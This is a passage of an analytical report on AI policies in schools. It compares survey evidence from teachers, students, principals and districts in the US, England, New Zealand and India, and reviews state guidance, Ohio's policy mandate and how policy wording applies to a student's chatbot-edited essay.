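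| Educators for Excellence | 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 | 1,000 full-time public school teachers | "How clear is your school's policy on the use of AI?" | 23% very clear; 25% somewhat clear; 26% no policy |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 18 March to 11 April 2025 | 2,232 public school teachers | Whether the school has an AI policy | 19% yes |
| Esbenshade and colleagues | 30 April 2025 into May | 979 public school science and mathematics teachers | "What is your district's current approach to GenAI use in education?" | 5% formal guidelines; 42% informal or in development; 48% none |
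| Yocam and colleagues, existence | Fall 2025 | Up to 1,987 public school teachers | Whether the school has an AI policy | 34.5% yes; 25.8% don't know |
| Yocam and colleagues, clarity | Fall 2025 | Teachers who reported a policy | How clear the policy is | 36.2% very or extremely clear |
| Gallup, 2026 | 9 February to 2 March 2026 | 2,069 public school teachers, for tasks that apply to them | "What type of guidance, if any, have you received", for ten tasks | 18% formal; 48% informal only; 34% none |
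| Ipsos | 27 April to 5 May 2026 | 545 K–12 teachers | "Does your school have each of the following or not?" | 33% formal policy on student use; 23% on teacher use |

The clearest evidence that wording affects the results comes from two surveys of the RAND panel, conducted within a few weeks of each other in spring 2025. One found that 19% of teachers had an AI policy, and the other found that 5% had formal guidelines. Hardly anything could have changed in schools in that time. The lower figure covers only science and mathematics teachers, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, since Gallup's 2026 survey found that guidance differed little by subject. The more likely reason is that Esbenshade and colleagues, who found the lower figure, gave teachers more answers to choose from. A teacher whose district had a draft policy, or a few rules in an email, might say yes when asked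 whether there is a policy, but choose "informal" or "in development" if given the option. Esbenshade and colleagues also asked about the district rather than the school.

Differences in which group a percentage is calculated from are easier to adjust for, because they need only arithmetic. They account for the gaps between 36.2% and 12.5% in the RAND–Gallup data and between 31% and 23% in the Educators for Excellence survey. Most of the rise from 19% to 34.5% during 2025 is probably a change over time, if Gallup kept the question the same.

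Two differences remain largely unexplained. The share of teachers who reported a policy in the Educators for Excellence survey is too high to be explained by wording, even with a generous allowance for it. The AI Index figure is also lower than every other rating of clarity, for reasons that are uncertain. If it is a share of all teachers, a strict question asked in spring 2025 could easily have produced it. Only 19% of teachers had a policy then, and if 36.2% of them had called it clear, they would have made up about 7% of all teachers, which is within ordinary sampling error of 6% for a survey of 1,000.

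The 6% is much harder to reconcile with the other evidence if it covers only teachers with a policy, as The Next Web reported. In both surveys that asked teachers to rate the clarity of a school policy, about a third of those who had one gave it a high rating. A demanding definition of "comprehensive" might have lowered that share to 6%, but none of the published surveys tested such a definition.

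### England, New Zealand and India

Surveys from other countries show that the problem isn't limited to the US, although they measure different things. The closest match to the US questions about whether a policy exists comes from England. In the National Education Union's *State of education*, an online survey the teachers' union ran from 5 to 16 February 2026, 49% of teachers in English state schools said their school had no AI policy for either staff or students, and 31% said it had policies for both. 66% said there was no policy specifically for students.

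The 66% with no student policy include the 49% with no policy at all, so the other 17% had a policy for staff only. That leaves about 3% with a policy for students only. Altogether, 48% of the English teachers reported rules for staff and 34% reported rules for students. The student figure is almost the same as the 33% that Ipsos found in the US that spring, but American teachers were less likely to report rules for themselves than for their students, the opposite of the English pattern.

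The share of English teachers without a student policy was also 66% in the union's 2025 survey, so there was no sign of progress in a year when the share of teachers using AI tools for work rose from 53% to 76%. The published answers about policies don't include "don't know", so some teachers who were unsure may have said there was no policy.

The National Education Union surveyed only its own members, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to reply. The union reweighted the answers to match official data on the school workforce, which corrects for differences in characteristics such as age or type of school but not for differences in opinion. It reports 9,408 teachers in one place and 10,311 in another, perhaps because some did not answer the questions on AI. Sampling error is negligible with either number, so any serious inaccuracy would come from who chose to take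 part. The survey is good evidence about the union's members, weaker evidence about all teachers in England, and weaker still about the number of schools. The union nevertheless presents the result as "half of schools", the same mistake Stanford HAI made with Gallup's student survey.

School leaders in England also want more help. In September 2026, the House of Commons Education Select Committee heard that schools were "desperate" for clearer AI guidance, according to Tes' *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (2026). This was testimony, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many schools feel that way.

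In New Zealand, the Education Review Office (ERO), the government agency that evaluates schools, surveyed 859 teachers and 472 school leaders in the first term of 2026. In ERO's *Ready or not* (2026), 28% of leaders said their school had a policy on teachers' use of AI for teaching, and another 41% said they were developing one. For students' use of AI in learning, 31% had a policy and 33% were developing one. Leaders are more likely than teachers to know whether a policy exists, so these percentages are closer to the actual share of schools with a policy than the US or English figures are, but they don't measure how many teachers know about the policies.

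New Zealand also offers some evidence that schools are more likely to have AI rules when an outside body requires them. The Ministry of Education only recommends local AI rules, but the New Zealand Qualifications Authority, which oversees the national school qualifications, requires secondary schools to cover AI in their assessment policies. More than three-quarters of secondary leaders reported a policy on AI in assessment, compared with 46% who had one on students' use of AI for learning. In primary schools, which the requirement does not cover, fewer than a quarter had rules for assessment. The requirement may not be the only cause of this gap, since primary school assessments carry lower stakes and there is less need for rules.

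Staff told ERO that existing policies on assessment were often too general. These policies made teachers responsible for the final judgment without specifying how they could use AI for marking, feedback or moderation (checking that teachers grade to the same standard). Students said that the rules for assessments were often clear, but that what they could do in class depended on the teacher. These accounts come from interviews and focus groups with 129 people, including staff, students and parents, and from visits to eight schools. They help explain why a teacher with a policy might still call it unclear, but cannot show how common that is. The survey covered only English-medium state and state-integrated schools with students in Year 5 or above, so it does not represent private schools, Māori-medium schools or schools that teach only younger children.

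One subheading in ERO's report states that around one in five leaders *don't* have a policy on how teachers use AI for assessment. This contradicts the paragraph beneath it, which reports that around one in five (23%) *do* have one.

The Indian evidence is the least comparable. QS I-GAUGE, a service that rates schools and universities, received voluntary responses from 1,209 teachers at 71 schools. According to Free Press Journal's *India's AI Education Push Faces Readiness Gap*, an August 2026 news agency report, 91% of the teachers thought schools needed to set clear boundaries for students' use of AI in academic work. This figure measures what teachers want, and they could agree whether their school already had excellent rules or none.

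The same teachers thought fairly well of their schools, with 86% saying their school was prepared to offer structured training. Schools that volunteer for a ratings organization's survey may well be more interested in AI than others. These schools contributed an average of 17 teachers each, and teachers at the same school would tend to give similar answers about it. The results describe opinion at those 71 schools and can't support the Free Press Journal's statement that only 13% of schools in India have achieved advanced AI integration, because 13% of 71 schools is about nine.

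## What students, principals and districts report

Teachers report AI policies less often than students, principals or district technology leaders do. Between January and May 2026, 79% of district technology leaders said their district had AI guidelines and 74% of students said their school had AI rules, but only 33% of teachers told Ipsos that their school had a formal policy on student use. Principals fall in between. Few schools can have adopted or dropped a policy in the weeks between these surveys, so most of the gap must come from who answered, what they knew and what they counted as a policy.

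### Students

In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 74% of K–12 students said their school had rules on AI, up from 51% a year earlier. Another 19% weren't sure whether their school had a policy, according to *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the Walton Family Foundation, one of the survey's sponsors. That leaves about 7% who said there were no rules. Gallup surveyed 656 K–12 students from 24 February to 4 March 2026.

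These results had been public for five months when Constantin wrote in The Next Web that half of students' schools had no policy. The claim was out of date, and it was doubtful even for 2025 because Gallup's 49% included students who didn't know whether their school had a policy. In 2026, unsure students outnumbered those who said no by almost three to one. If the 49% had split the same way, only about 13% of students would have said in 2025 that their school had no rules. The 2025 split may have been different, since students could have become less unsure over the year.

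The rise is too large to be chance. The margin of sampling error was 5.4 points in 2026 and 3.3 points in 2025, which gives a margin of about 6 points for the change (the square root of 5.4² + 3.3²). The 2025 survey started at age 13 and the 2026 survey at 14, and older students may be more likely to have rules. But even if 13-year-olds had made up a fifth of the students in 2025 and none of them had reported rules, the figure for the others would have been only 64%.

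School rules also became more permissive. Among students who reported a policy, 65% said they could use AI for schoolwork, up from 55%. As a share of all students, the figure rose from 28% to 48%. *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026), an Education Week interview with Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski, gives the 65% as if it covered every student. Gallup counted students as allowed to use AI even if they said it depended on the assignment or the teacher, so some of these rules may leave the decision to teachers. Hrynowski told Walsh that schools "are struggling themselves to figure out what the rules are". Gallup's 2026 report has no new rating of how clear students find the rules, so it is uncertain whether clarity improved as more schools adopted them.

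Project Tomorrow's finding that 61% of students in grades 6–12 did not know or were unsure whether there was a policy is much harder to reconcile with Gallup's results. K-12 Dive dates the finding to the 2024–25 school year, when 51% of Gallup's students reported rules, so at most 49% could have been unsure. Something other than timing must explain the difference. Some of Project Tomorrow's students were only in sixth grade (about age 11), and their schools may not have been typical. The wording of the questions may also have mattered, because Gallup asked about "rules", and a student who knows that a teacher forbids chatbots may not know whether the school has a "policy".

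### Principals

Principals are more likely than students or teachers to know what their school has officially adopted. In spring 2024, only 18% of principals told RAND that their school or district had provided any policy or guidance on AI (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*). The survey had 3,631 respondents.

By December 2024, 31% of public schools had a written policy on students' use of AI. This figure comes from the School Pulse Panel, a nationally representative federal survey, and is one of the few that measure the share of schools. Child Trends, a research organization, reports that another 18% were planning a policy and 30% had no plans for one.

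RAND surveyed principals again in 2025 for its report *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind*. Forty-five percent said their school or district had a policy on AI, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). The questions in these three surveys differ too much to measure the growth exactly, but the 2024 figure was the lowest even though that year's question counted guidance as well as policies.

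A more recent survey found no further increase. For *AI Diffusion Gaps*, the economists Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 principals between December 2025 and February 2026, and 58% said their school had no written policy on generative AI, so at most 42% had one. The most likely reason this is no higher than RAND's 45% is that the answers may describe an earlier date, since a note to the chart gives policy status "as of June 2025". Other possible reasons are that the survey asked specifically about written policies and included private schools.

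Fewer than 2% of the principals the researchers invited took part. To check whether this distorted the results, the researchers offered randomly chosen principals a guaranteed payment of $5 to $20, which raised the response rate by 35–47%. The differences between types of school were about the same among principals who responded only because they were paid. This gives some reassurance about those differences, but it doesn't test the 58% figure. Even with the larger payments, about 98% of principals did not respond.

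When asked about their school's stance on student use of AI, 48% of the same principals chose an answer saying that the school actively encouraged it "with clear rules". Since at most 42% had a written policy, at least 6% reported clear rules without one. Some principals may have chosen the answer for the word "encouraged" and paid little attention to the rest. Still, 48% is far higher than the 12.5% of all teachers who reported a clear policy in the fall 2025 teacher survey.

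The College Board's main policy figures are sometimes taken for principals' answers, but they come from a June 2025 survey of 364 high school and district administrators. Adair and colleagues report that:

- 39% did not allow students to use generative AI
- 19% allowed it and had no policy
- 16% left the policy to individual teachers
- 13% encouraged it in all classes
- 12% left the policy to departments or grade levels.

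They conclude that a minority of schools have "official, uniform" policies. This is true only if bans don't count, though a ban is about as uniform as a policy can be. The 39% that ban AI and the 13% that encourage it in every class add up to 52%. Counting every arrangement except "no policy" gives 80%, or 41% without the bans.

The College Board surveyed only about 100 principals in December 2024, all at schools offering AP courses. Their answers on policy cover only their own approach. At schools that let students use AI, about 16% of principals said they encouraged appropriate use and had put specific guidelines in place, compared with 10% of AP teachers. Eight percent of principals said their school blocked all generative AI tools on its network, and 37% said it restricted access in some other way. A student who finds ChatGPT blocked on a school laptop might reasonably call that a rule,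 even if the school has never written one.

### A likely source for the 6%

RAND's 2025 report also seems to be where the AI Index got its 6%. In RAND's survey, 34% of teachers said their school or district had a policy on AI and academic integrity, eSchool News reports. Most of those teachers described the policy as "limited rather than clear and comprehensive", according to Route Fifty. The Index's editors used nearly the same phrase, "clear, comprehensive policies", on a page that links to RAND's work. The match is strong but unconfirmed, because neither news summary mentions 6%.

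If RAND is the source, the 6% is probably a share of all teachers. If it were a share of teachers with a policy, almost all of them would have called their policy limited, and "the majority" would be an odd way to describe that. Six percent of all teachers is about 18% of those with a policy (6 divided by 34). That is still only about half the 36.2% who called their policy very or extremely clear in the fall 2025 survey, but a policy can be clear without being comprehensive.

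It would also mean that The Next Web's headline was too broad. The teachers would have been rating rules on AI and cheating, not their school's whole AI policy, and would have done so in the 2024–25 school year, more than a year before the story appeared.

### Districts

The people who manage districts' technology report the highest figure. Their professional association, the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), surveyed 607 districts from mid-January to the start of March 2026. In its *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), 79% reported having guidelines on AI, compared with 57% in 2025.

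Many of these guidelines are additions to older documents. Districts could give more than one answer:

- 56% had updated their acceptable use policy, which normally sets the rules for school computers and networks.
- 46% had updated their academic integrity rules.
- 38% had a new policy specifically on AI, twice as many as in 2025.
- 34% had updated their data privacy rules.
- 19% had updated their rules for adopting teaching materials and technology.

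At least 41% of districts therefore had AI guidelines but no AI policy (79 minus 38). A teacher in one of these districts could accurately tell a pollster that it had no AI policy.

The 79% may also be somewhat too high for the country as a whole. CoSN emailed the survey to technology leaders but also let people respond through a public link, and leaders interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. CoSN reports a margin of error of 4 points, which doesn't account for this self-selection. Six states had no respondents.

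School AI guidelines aren't always useful. Bellwether (2025), an education nonprofit, surveyed 102 school system leaders in fall 2024 and found that many were waiting to adopt a policy. Existing policies tended to be vague and gave teachers limited guidance. The sample was small, and districts have written many new rules since, but one would expect leaders to give a more flattering picture than teachers would.

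The table compares the groups in each year.

| Who answered | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| District technology leaders | 57% had AI guidelines (CoSN) | 79% had AI guidelines (CoSN) |
| Students | 51% reported AI rules (Gallup) | 74% reported AI rules (Gallup) |
| Principals | 45% reported an AI policy (RAND, in eSchool News) | At most 42% reported a written policy, possibly as of June 2025 (Campos and Singleton) |
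| Teachers | 19% reported an AI policy (Gallup, spring); 34% reported a policy on AI and academic integrity (RAND, in eSchool News) | 33% reported a formal policy on student use (Ipsos) |

### Why the answers differ

Change over time can't explain why the groups disagree, since the gap between teachers and districts was already wide in 2025. In repeat surveys, CoSN found that the share of districts with guidelines rose by 22 points in a year, and Gallup found that the share of students reporting rules rose by 23. The two organizations surveyed very different people, so such similar increases are good evidence that schools adopted more rules.

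Another possibility is that districts write policies but don't pass them on, which certainly happens to some extent. In fall 2025, a quarter of teachers did not know whether their school had a policy. According to eSchool News, RAND found a similar pattern with training. While 35% of district leaders said their schools trained students to use AI, more than 80% of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

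However, students report rules more than twice as often as teachers report formal policies. If the only problem were that district policies weren't being passed down, students should know least about them. Students may be getting these rules from their teachers. A teacher who tells a class not to use ChatGPT on an essay has given 30 students a rule, but may still answer "no" when asked whether the school has a formal policy.

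Students might also be more aware of AI policies because the policies are mainly about students. EdSurge's *Study*, a review of school and district AI policies, found that most were about student conduct and left questions about staff use largely unanswered. That helps to explain why so few teachers receive formal guidance on their own work, but it doesn't explain Ipsos' 33%, because that question was about students' use.

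Different meanings of "policy" can produce a gap about as large as the one between teachers' answers and those of students and districts, without anyone being misinformed. The teachers' figure, 33% in early 2026, was 41 points below the students' and 46 points below the districts'. CoSN's survey result drops by 41 points if only a new AI policy counts, and the College Board's drops by 39 points if bans don't count.

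Estimates of how many schools ban AI vary just as much. The College Board's figure is 39%. About 6% of principals told Campos and Singleton that their school prohibited student use, and 1% of districts told CoSN that they banned AI. The College Board first asked whether the school or district allowed generative AI. Campos and Singleton also offered the answer "discouraged but not banned", which 46% of principals chose. CoSN asked about the district's approach to AI in general, and a district that bans AI for homework may well use it for office work.

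Wording affects teachers' answers too. In spring 2025, 19% of teachers told Gallup that their school had an AI policy, yet 34% told RAND that theirs had one on AI and academic integrity, even though that subject is narrower. RAND's question also covered guidance, according to Route Fifty, and mentioning cheating may have reminded teachers of rules they don't think of as AI policy. The narrower subject probably doesn't explain why teachers were less likely than principals to report a policy to RAND, because Campos and Singleton found that nearly all AI policies cover academic honesty.

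The effect of different samples is harder to judge. Gallup's students were aged 14 to 18, so nearly all would have been in high school, while the teacher surveys include elementary schools, which have less reason to adopt AI rules. As an extreme case, suppose half of Ipsos' teachers worked in elementary schools and none of those schools had a policy. The share of the remaining teachers whose schools had a policy would then be 66%, not far below the students' 74%. The real effect must be smaller, but measuring it would require results for high school teachers alone.

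Even if every teacher who answered "don't know" in fall 2025 had a policy, the total with one would be 60%, compared with the 79% of districts that had guidelines a few months later. Some teachers who said "no" probably work in districts with guidelines. They may never have heard of the guidelines, or they may know the document but not consider it an AI policy. The existing data can't separate these two groups. To do so, researchers would have to survey teachers and officials in the same districts and read the documents. Adair and colleagues note that they did not check whether staff at the same school gave different answers.

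### Richer and poorer schools

In Gallup's 2025 survey, students in the richest counties were about twice as likely as those in the poorest to report AI rules. Principals' answers suggest that richer schools are also more likely to have rules, not just better at telling students about them. Kaufman and colleagues found that 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools reported policy or guidance on AI in spring 2024, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. They classed schools by the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, which was under 25% in the first group and at least 75% in the second.

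Lower-income students were still the least likely to report rules in Gallup's 2026 survey. They were more likely than other students to say that their school provided AI tools, and those who had rules were more likely to say that the rules let them use AI. Lower-income students therefore seem to have enough access to AI at school, but to be more likely to use it without knowing of any rules.

Campos and Singleton measured how far schools had integrated AI with an index of seven components, including written policy, staff training, teachers' use of AI and plans for the future. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored modestly lower, by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of disadvantage. Because policy is only one part of the index, this result doesn't show how much less likely these schools are to have a written policy.

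RAND researchers have suggested two reasons for the gap. Julia Kaufman told Education Week that teachers and principals in poorer schools use AI less, so their leaders probably feel less need to provide guidance. Her colleague Melissa Diliberti said that schools in high-poverty districts may lack the spare time and resources they need to try AI out. These districts were also less likely to have trained teachers on AI. K-12 Dive reported that 39% had done so by fall 2024, compared with 67% of low-poverty districts.

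Campos and Singleton found that the gap hardly changed when they accounted for principals' beliefs about AI, budgets and reported obstacles. Accounting for district size reduced it by about 36%, and adding spending per pupil made little further difference, so money alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. District size may matter because a large district can write one policy for dozens of schools, while a small one has to do much the same work for two or three.

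Charter and private schools, which often have no district to do this work for them, also scored lower on the index than traditional public schools. Their rules aren't necessarily less clear, since charter school teachers in the Educators for Excellence survey were more likely than those in traditional public schools to call their AI policy very clear.

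## What state and district documents tell teachers

Researchers and reporters have read much of the states' public guidance on AI in schools and found a lot of general advice but few binding rules. The documents offer little help with ordinary cases, such as a student editing an essay with a chatbot.

### How many states have guidance

By September 2026, about 38 states had AI guidance or rules from a state body. Stanford HAI counted 30 in January 2026, and Education Week (2024) reported a handful (at least five) two years before that.

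The education technology organization Playlab keeps a directory of AI guidance that listed 40 states and Puerto Rico in September. The figure of 38 states excludes Arizona and Tennessee because their guidance doesn't come from the state itself. A university institute wrote Arizona's, and Tennessee's comes from the state school boards association.

Other counts are a little lower. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*. They started from a list dated 31 August and accepted only documents from state education departments, which ruled out Arizona's. Their set also lacks Florida, Idaho and Vermont. Florida adopted its rules in September and Idaho in mid-August, so timing probably explains those two omissions.

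The 36 documents total 1,539 pages, of which Illinois accounts for 408 and Hawaii for two. The median length is 25 pages. Thirty-four of the documents address teachers directly, but only eight address students.

### How much of it binds anyone

Very little of this guidance is binding. The California Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes the state's guidance as "in no way required to be followed". California districts can therefore ignore the state's advice on homework, but they must still obey the federal and state laws on student data privacy listed in the same notice.

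The Expanding Computing Education Pathways (ECEP) Alliance reviewed statewide AI policies and found the same pattern across the country. Stanford HAI, which prepared the Index's education chapter with ECEP and two other organizations, summarizes the review on a single page. ECEP found state guidance "largely nonbinding and decentralized". Most states relied on existing federal privacy laws instead of writing AI-specific mandates. They left local bodies, usually districts, to write the rules, vet the tools and put both into practice. How well that goes depends on local capacity, such as funding and the number of trained teachers.

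ECEP also found that states recognize the need for teacher training but have no state-level standards for training programs or funding. The same chapter reports that five states have set aside money for professional development in AI education, so some states are evidently funding training even if none has set a standard for it.

Advice can affect what schools do even when it isn't binding. Memon and colleagues describe guidance as "soft law" because organizations often comply with it in case it later becomes binding. Schools may also delay writing their own rules until the state publishes its advice, as the high school in Streator, Illinois, was doing in May 2026. The state board published its guidance in July. The guidance is advisory because the legislature had asked for recommendations rather than rules, so Streator still has to write its own policy.

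Counts of states with AI laws vary because they measure different things:

- In May 2026, Langreo reported at least seven states with laws requiring districts to develop AI policies.
- In early September, Chalkbeat (2026), an education news site, counted at least 13 states with any law on AI in education. Most often these laws told state agencies and districts to write guidance.
- Bushweller (2025), in *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?*, a tracker last updated on 16 November 2026, counts at least 11 states with a "comprehensive policy" on AI in schools.

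The first count matters most to a teacher, because those laws should at least produce a local policy, though they may not specify what goes into it. Florida, for example, has both required policies and specified some of their contents. Its State Board of Education adopted a rule on 16 September 2026 that covers academic integrity, data protection and teacher training, according to Playlab. Schools must notify parents about AI tools that students use directly, and must offer an alternative without AI to those who opt out. Districts have until 1 July 2027 to make their policies comply.

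### Little practical help with cheating

Memon and colleagues found that 35 of their 36 documents addressed academic integrity. The exception was New Jersey's, a three-page set of resources and definitions. But the researchers recorded only whether each topic appeared, so a single sentence counted as much as a chapter.

In a review published on 2 September, Chalkbeat counted guidance from at least 37 states and the District of Columbia, and found few concrete steps to stop or deter students from having AI do their work. The documents often gave academic integrity a page or a few paragraphs, and gave more space to AI literacy and ways for teachers to save time.

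Chalkbeat did not publish a count of how many documents offered a concrete strategy, so its main finding is a reporter's judgment. It gives one rough figure, that more than a third of states urge schools not to rely solely on software that claims to detect AI writing. That advice is sound, since these tools miss AI text and sometimes flag students' own work, but it only warns against relying on one method. Many states offer little else besides an acceptable use policy. California adds a list of questions for districts to consider when they write their own integrity rules.

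Justin Reich, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chalkbeat that nobody yet knows which policies would stop cheating: "There's no evidence-based policy." If he is right, state officials have no proven strategies to list, but they could still define their terms. They don't need an experiment to decide whether a sentence that a chatbot rewrote counts as the student's own work. Chalkbeat found that states' acceptable use policies make only some of these distinctions.

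The guidance is also vague about who should do what. Memon and colleagues found that 92% of the documents mention professional development, but report that the documents don't specify who should run it, who should attend or what it should achieve. Oklahoma has "District Technology Teams" develop district AI policy but doesn't name the staff who would be accountable. A teacher with a question about an essay may not be able to tell from such a document whom to ask.

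Large districts have gone further than most states. Chalkbeat reports that most of the country's ten largest districts have written or are working on more specific policies against cheating with AI, and that five explicitly discourage detection tools. But New York City delayed its guidance for months amid a backlash before announcing a new policy around the start of September.

### Ohio's deadline

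Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026, but set few requirements for its content. The requirement, which takes up two short paragraphs of the Ohio Revised Code, also applies to community schools (Ohio's term for charter schools) and STEM schools. The state education department's model policy has to cover appropriate use of AI by students and staff, but district policies don't.

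The section does not specify what a district's policy must contain, so, read literally, it would allow a policy one sentence long. It also sets no penalty for missing the deadline and does not require districts to send their policies to the state.

Legislators may have intended this. Andrew Brenner, who chairs the Ohio Senate's education committee, told the Dayton Daily News that he and many colleagues felt it was time for schools to decide how they would use AI. The legislature required districts to make a decision but let them choose what it would be. It also told the department to collect data on how schools use AI, which could eventually show what districts chose.

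Tennessee passed a law in 2024 requiring every district and charter school to adopt an AI policy, so WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026) is wrong to call Ohio the first. The Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE, 2026) points out that Ohio went further than California, where the legislature also ordered a model policy but let districts choose whether to adopt one.

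Ohio districts can comply most easily by using the state's model policy, which the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce lets them adopt as written or customize. The law firm KJK, in *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), advises that adopting the model policy makes a district compliant but "will not, by itself, make the district safe". KJK sees the widest gap in special education.

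A district that adopts the model also has work to do before teachers can apply it. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce wrote that a district "should specify procedures" for investigating suspected misuse, but did not supply any. The model also bans unapproved tools, so the district has to approve some before any can be used. If a school board adopts the text unchanged on 30 June, it meets the deadline, but if it has approved no tools by the time school opens, its policy, read strictly, bans every chatbot.

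Most of what is known about compliance comes from local news. The Morning Journal's *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity* (2026) reported that one board was still discussing the new requirements in June, the month before the deadline. In late September, Haq's *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (2026) reported that each district in the region was implementing the requirement in its own way. Because this section doesn't require districts to file their policies, a reliable statewide count would probably require asking each one.

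If most districts did comply and teachers have heard about the policies, surveys should show a large increase in the share of Ohio teachers who say a policy exists, but they might show no increase in the share who say it is clear.

### Testing the wording on an essay

The effect of a policy's wording is clearest with the student's essay. The chatbot may have corrected commas, rewritten every second sentence, or rearranged the argument and added a conclusion.

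Maryland's guidance, as Memon and colleagues quote it, is among the more general. It recommends using AI to "support engagement with complex ideas, provide appropriate scaffolding and feedback", and to personalize learning. Correcting commas probably counts as feedback. Whether AI can give more help than that depends on what "appropriate" means, which is what the teacher wanted to know.

TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, a template from a group of education and technology organizations, looks more specific because it lists permitted uses. One entry allows AI to "help students organize thoughts and content, and help review content". Rearranging the argument seems to count as organizing content, but rewriting sentences is neither organizing nor reviewing. A student would therefore be safer letting a chatbot restructure an essay than letting it polish the prose, which is surely unintended.

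Georgia uses a traffic-light scale. According to Playlab's summary, red means AI is not allowed, yellow means it is allowed for "content creation assistance", and green means it is encouraged with proper citation. Red and green settle the essay case, but yellow only partly settles it, because a new conclusion could count as either assistance or work the student should have done.

The strictest text is a proposal by Sara Brescia, a school board member in Manassas, Virginia, to add AI misuse to the district's code of student conduct. According to Chalkbeat, her rule would have let students use AI only with a teacher's permission, required them to cite it, and barred them from passing off AI-generated content as their own. Penalties would have gone up to expulsion.

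The table applies each text to the three versions of the essay, going by the wording alone.

| Text | Commas corrected | Every second sentence rewritten | Argument rearranged, conclusion added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland guidance | Probably allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| TeachAI template | Allowed | Not covered | Rearranging seems allowed; the conclusion is not covered |
| Georgia, red | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
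| Georgia, yellow | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Georgia, green | Allowed if cited | Allowed if cited | Allowed if cited |
| Manassas proposal, without permission | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The documents that treat all three versions alike give the clearest answers. Under them, teachers don't have to distinguish correcting from rewriting, though most would care about the difference. Under the Manassas proposal, a student who let a chatbot fix the commas without asking would have broken the same rule as one who let it write the ending.

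A clear rule can also be hard to enforce. The other Manassas board members voted the proposal down in late July. One of them, Lisa Stevens, worried that it would burden teachers without giving them any way to identify AI-generated work. Her objection also applies to Georgia's red assignments, where a teacher would know that the editing was forbidden but might not be able to tell whether it had happened.

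### Who should settle the details

People who want schools and teachers to decide the details point to differences among subjects, ages and assignments. Vermont's guidance recommends no chatbots for children up to second grade, which would not be suitable advice for a high school. Tools also differ. Puerto Rico authorizes only Microsoft Copilot for students aged 13 and over, according to Playlab, and instructions written for one product may not suit a district that has bought another.

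A second argument, which CRPE makes in its 2026 report on state education agencies, is that nobody knows enough to write good rules for everyone. CRPE expects most implementation decisions to stay local. A teacher who gives one class bad instructions can correct them the next day, but a mistake in a state rule affects every school until officials revise it. Memon and colleagues also acknowledge that very prescriptive guidance could overburden districts and go out of date as the technology changes.

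Local freedom would be more valuable if it led districts and states to try different things, but they do so less than one might expect. Of the 36 documents that Memon and colleagues analyzed, 28 cite TeachAI. Wyoming uses TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Playlab reports that most Tennessee districts adopt the school boards association's model verbatim. Montana's school boards association has also supplied "boilerplate", and GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026) describes three districts considering how much of it to adopt or modify.

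Copying a template is sensible for a small district with nobody to draft a policy, but a template written for every district tends to be general. TeachAI's includes a note suggesting that schools specify who will set the boundaries for classes and assignments. If a district leaves the template unchanged, teachers get neither a common rule nor one written for their school.

Supporters of common rules worry about uneven treatment. Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester described her state's school AI policies as "all over the map" in Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. Some districts encourage AI and others restrict it, and she considers a district with little or no guidance the worst case. ECEP's findings support her concern, because if the quality of the rules depends on local capacity, the districts with the fewest staff will tend to have the weakest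 rules.

Expertise is also scarce. Eric Klopfer of MIT, quoted in MIT RAISE's *Is using AI cheating?*, doubts that people know enough to update AI rules as often as needed. States face this problem too, but finding a few experts for a state agency is easier than finding them for every district.

The argument for central decisions is strongest for vetting tools. The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026) proposes that states review AI products for safety, privacy and effectiveness so that each district doesn't have to. A chatbot's security is the same in every district, so separate reviews mostly repeat the same work.

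Shared guidance can help teachers without being law. Justin Wax, a junior high school principal in Louisiana, told Langreo that his state's guidance makes it easier to determine which uses are acceptable, so teachers can decide "whether I want to use this, not whether I can". This is one principal's view. Joseph South of the training organization ISTE+ASCD told her that state guidelines are often too broad for the classroom, so district leaders have to translate them for their staff.

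The two sides are largely arguing about different decisions. Privacy rules, approved tools and the format for disclosing AI help depend little on the subject or the assignment, so a state or district can settle them once. How much help a student may have with an essay depends on the essay's purpose, which the teacher can judge best.

A shared scale such as Georgia's combines the two approaches by defining the labels and letting the teacher choose one for each assignment. The labels have to separate correcting from rewriting, and "content creation assistance" is too vague to do that. Washington and New Mexico use five levels. Extra levels can allow finer distinctions, but they also give teachers more to explain to students.

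## How teachers interpret and apply the rules

When official rules don't settle a case, teachers have to decide for themselves, and researchers have interviewed some of them about how they do it. In interviews, teachers can explain what they took a rule to mean and why, which can show how confusion arises. The interviews can't show how common that confusion is, because each study discussed here included only 6 to 22 educators, mostly volunteers, who could easily differ from teachers in general.

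### Teachers working without a policy

In *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers from one large US school district in spring 2025. The district had been encouraging staff to use AI since 2023 and had adopted MagicSchool AI, a platform designed for teachers, but had no formal policy on AI in the classroom. Its director of educational technology emailed teachers about the study, and the researchers picked a varied group from those who were interested. Recruiting volunteers this way probably attracted keen AI users. Of the 17 teachers who said how often they used AI, 12 used it at least a few times a week.

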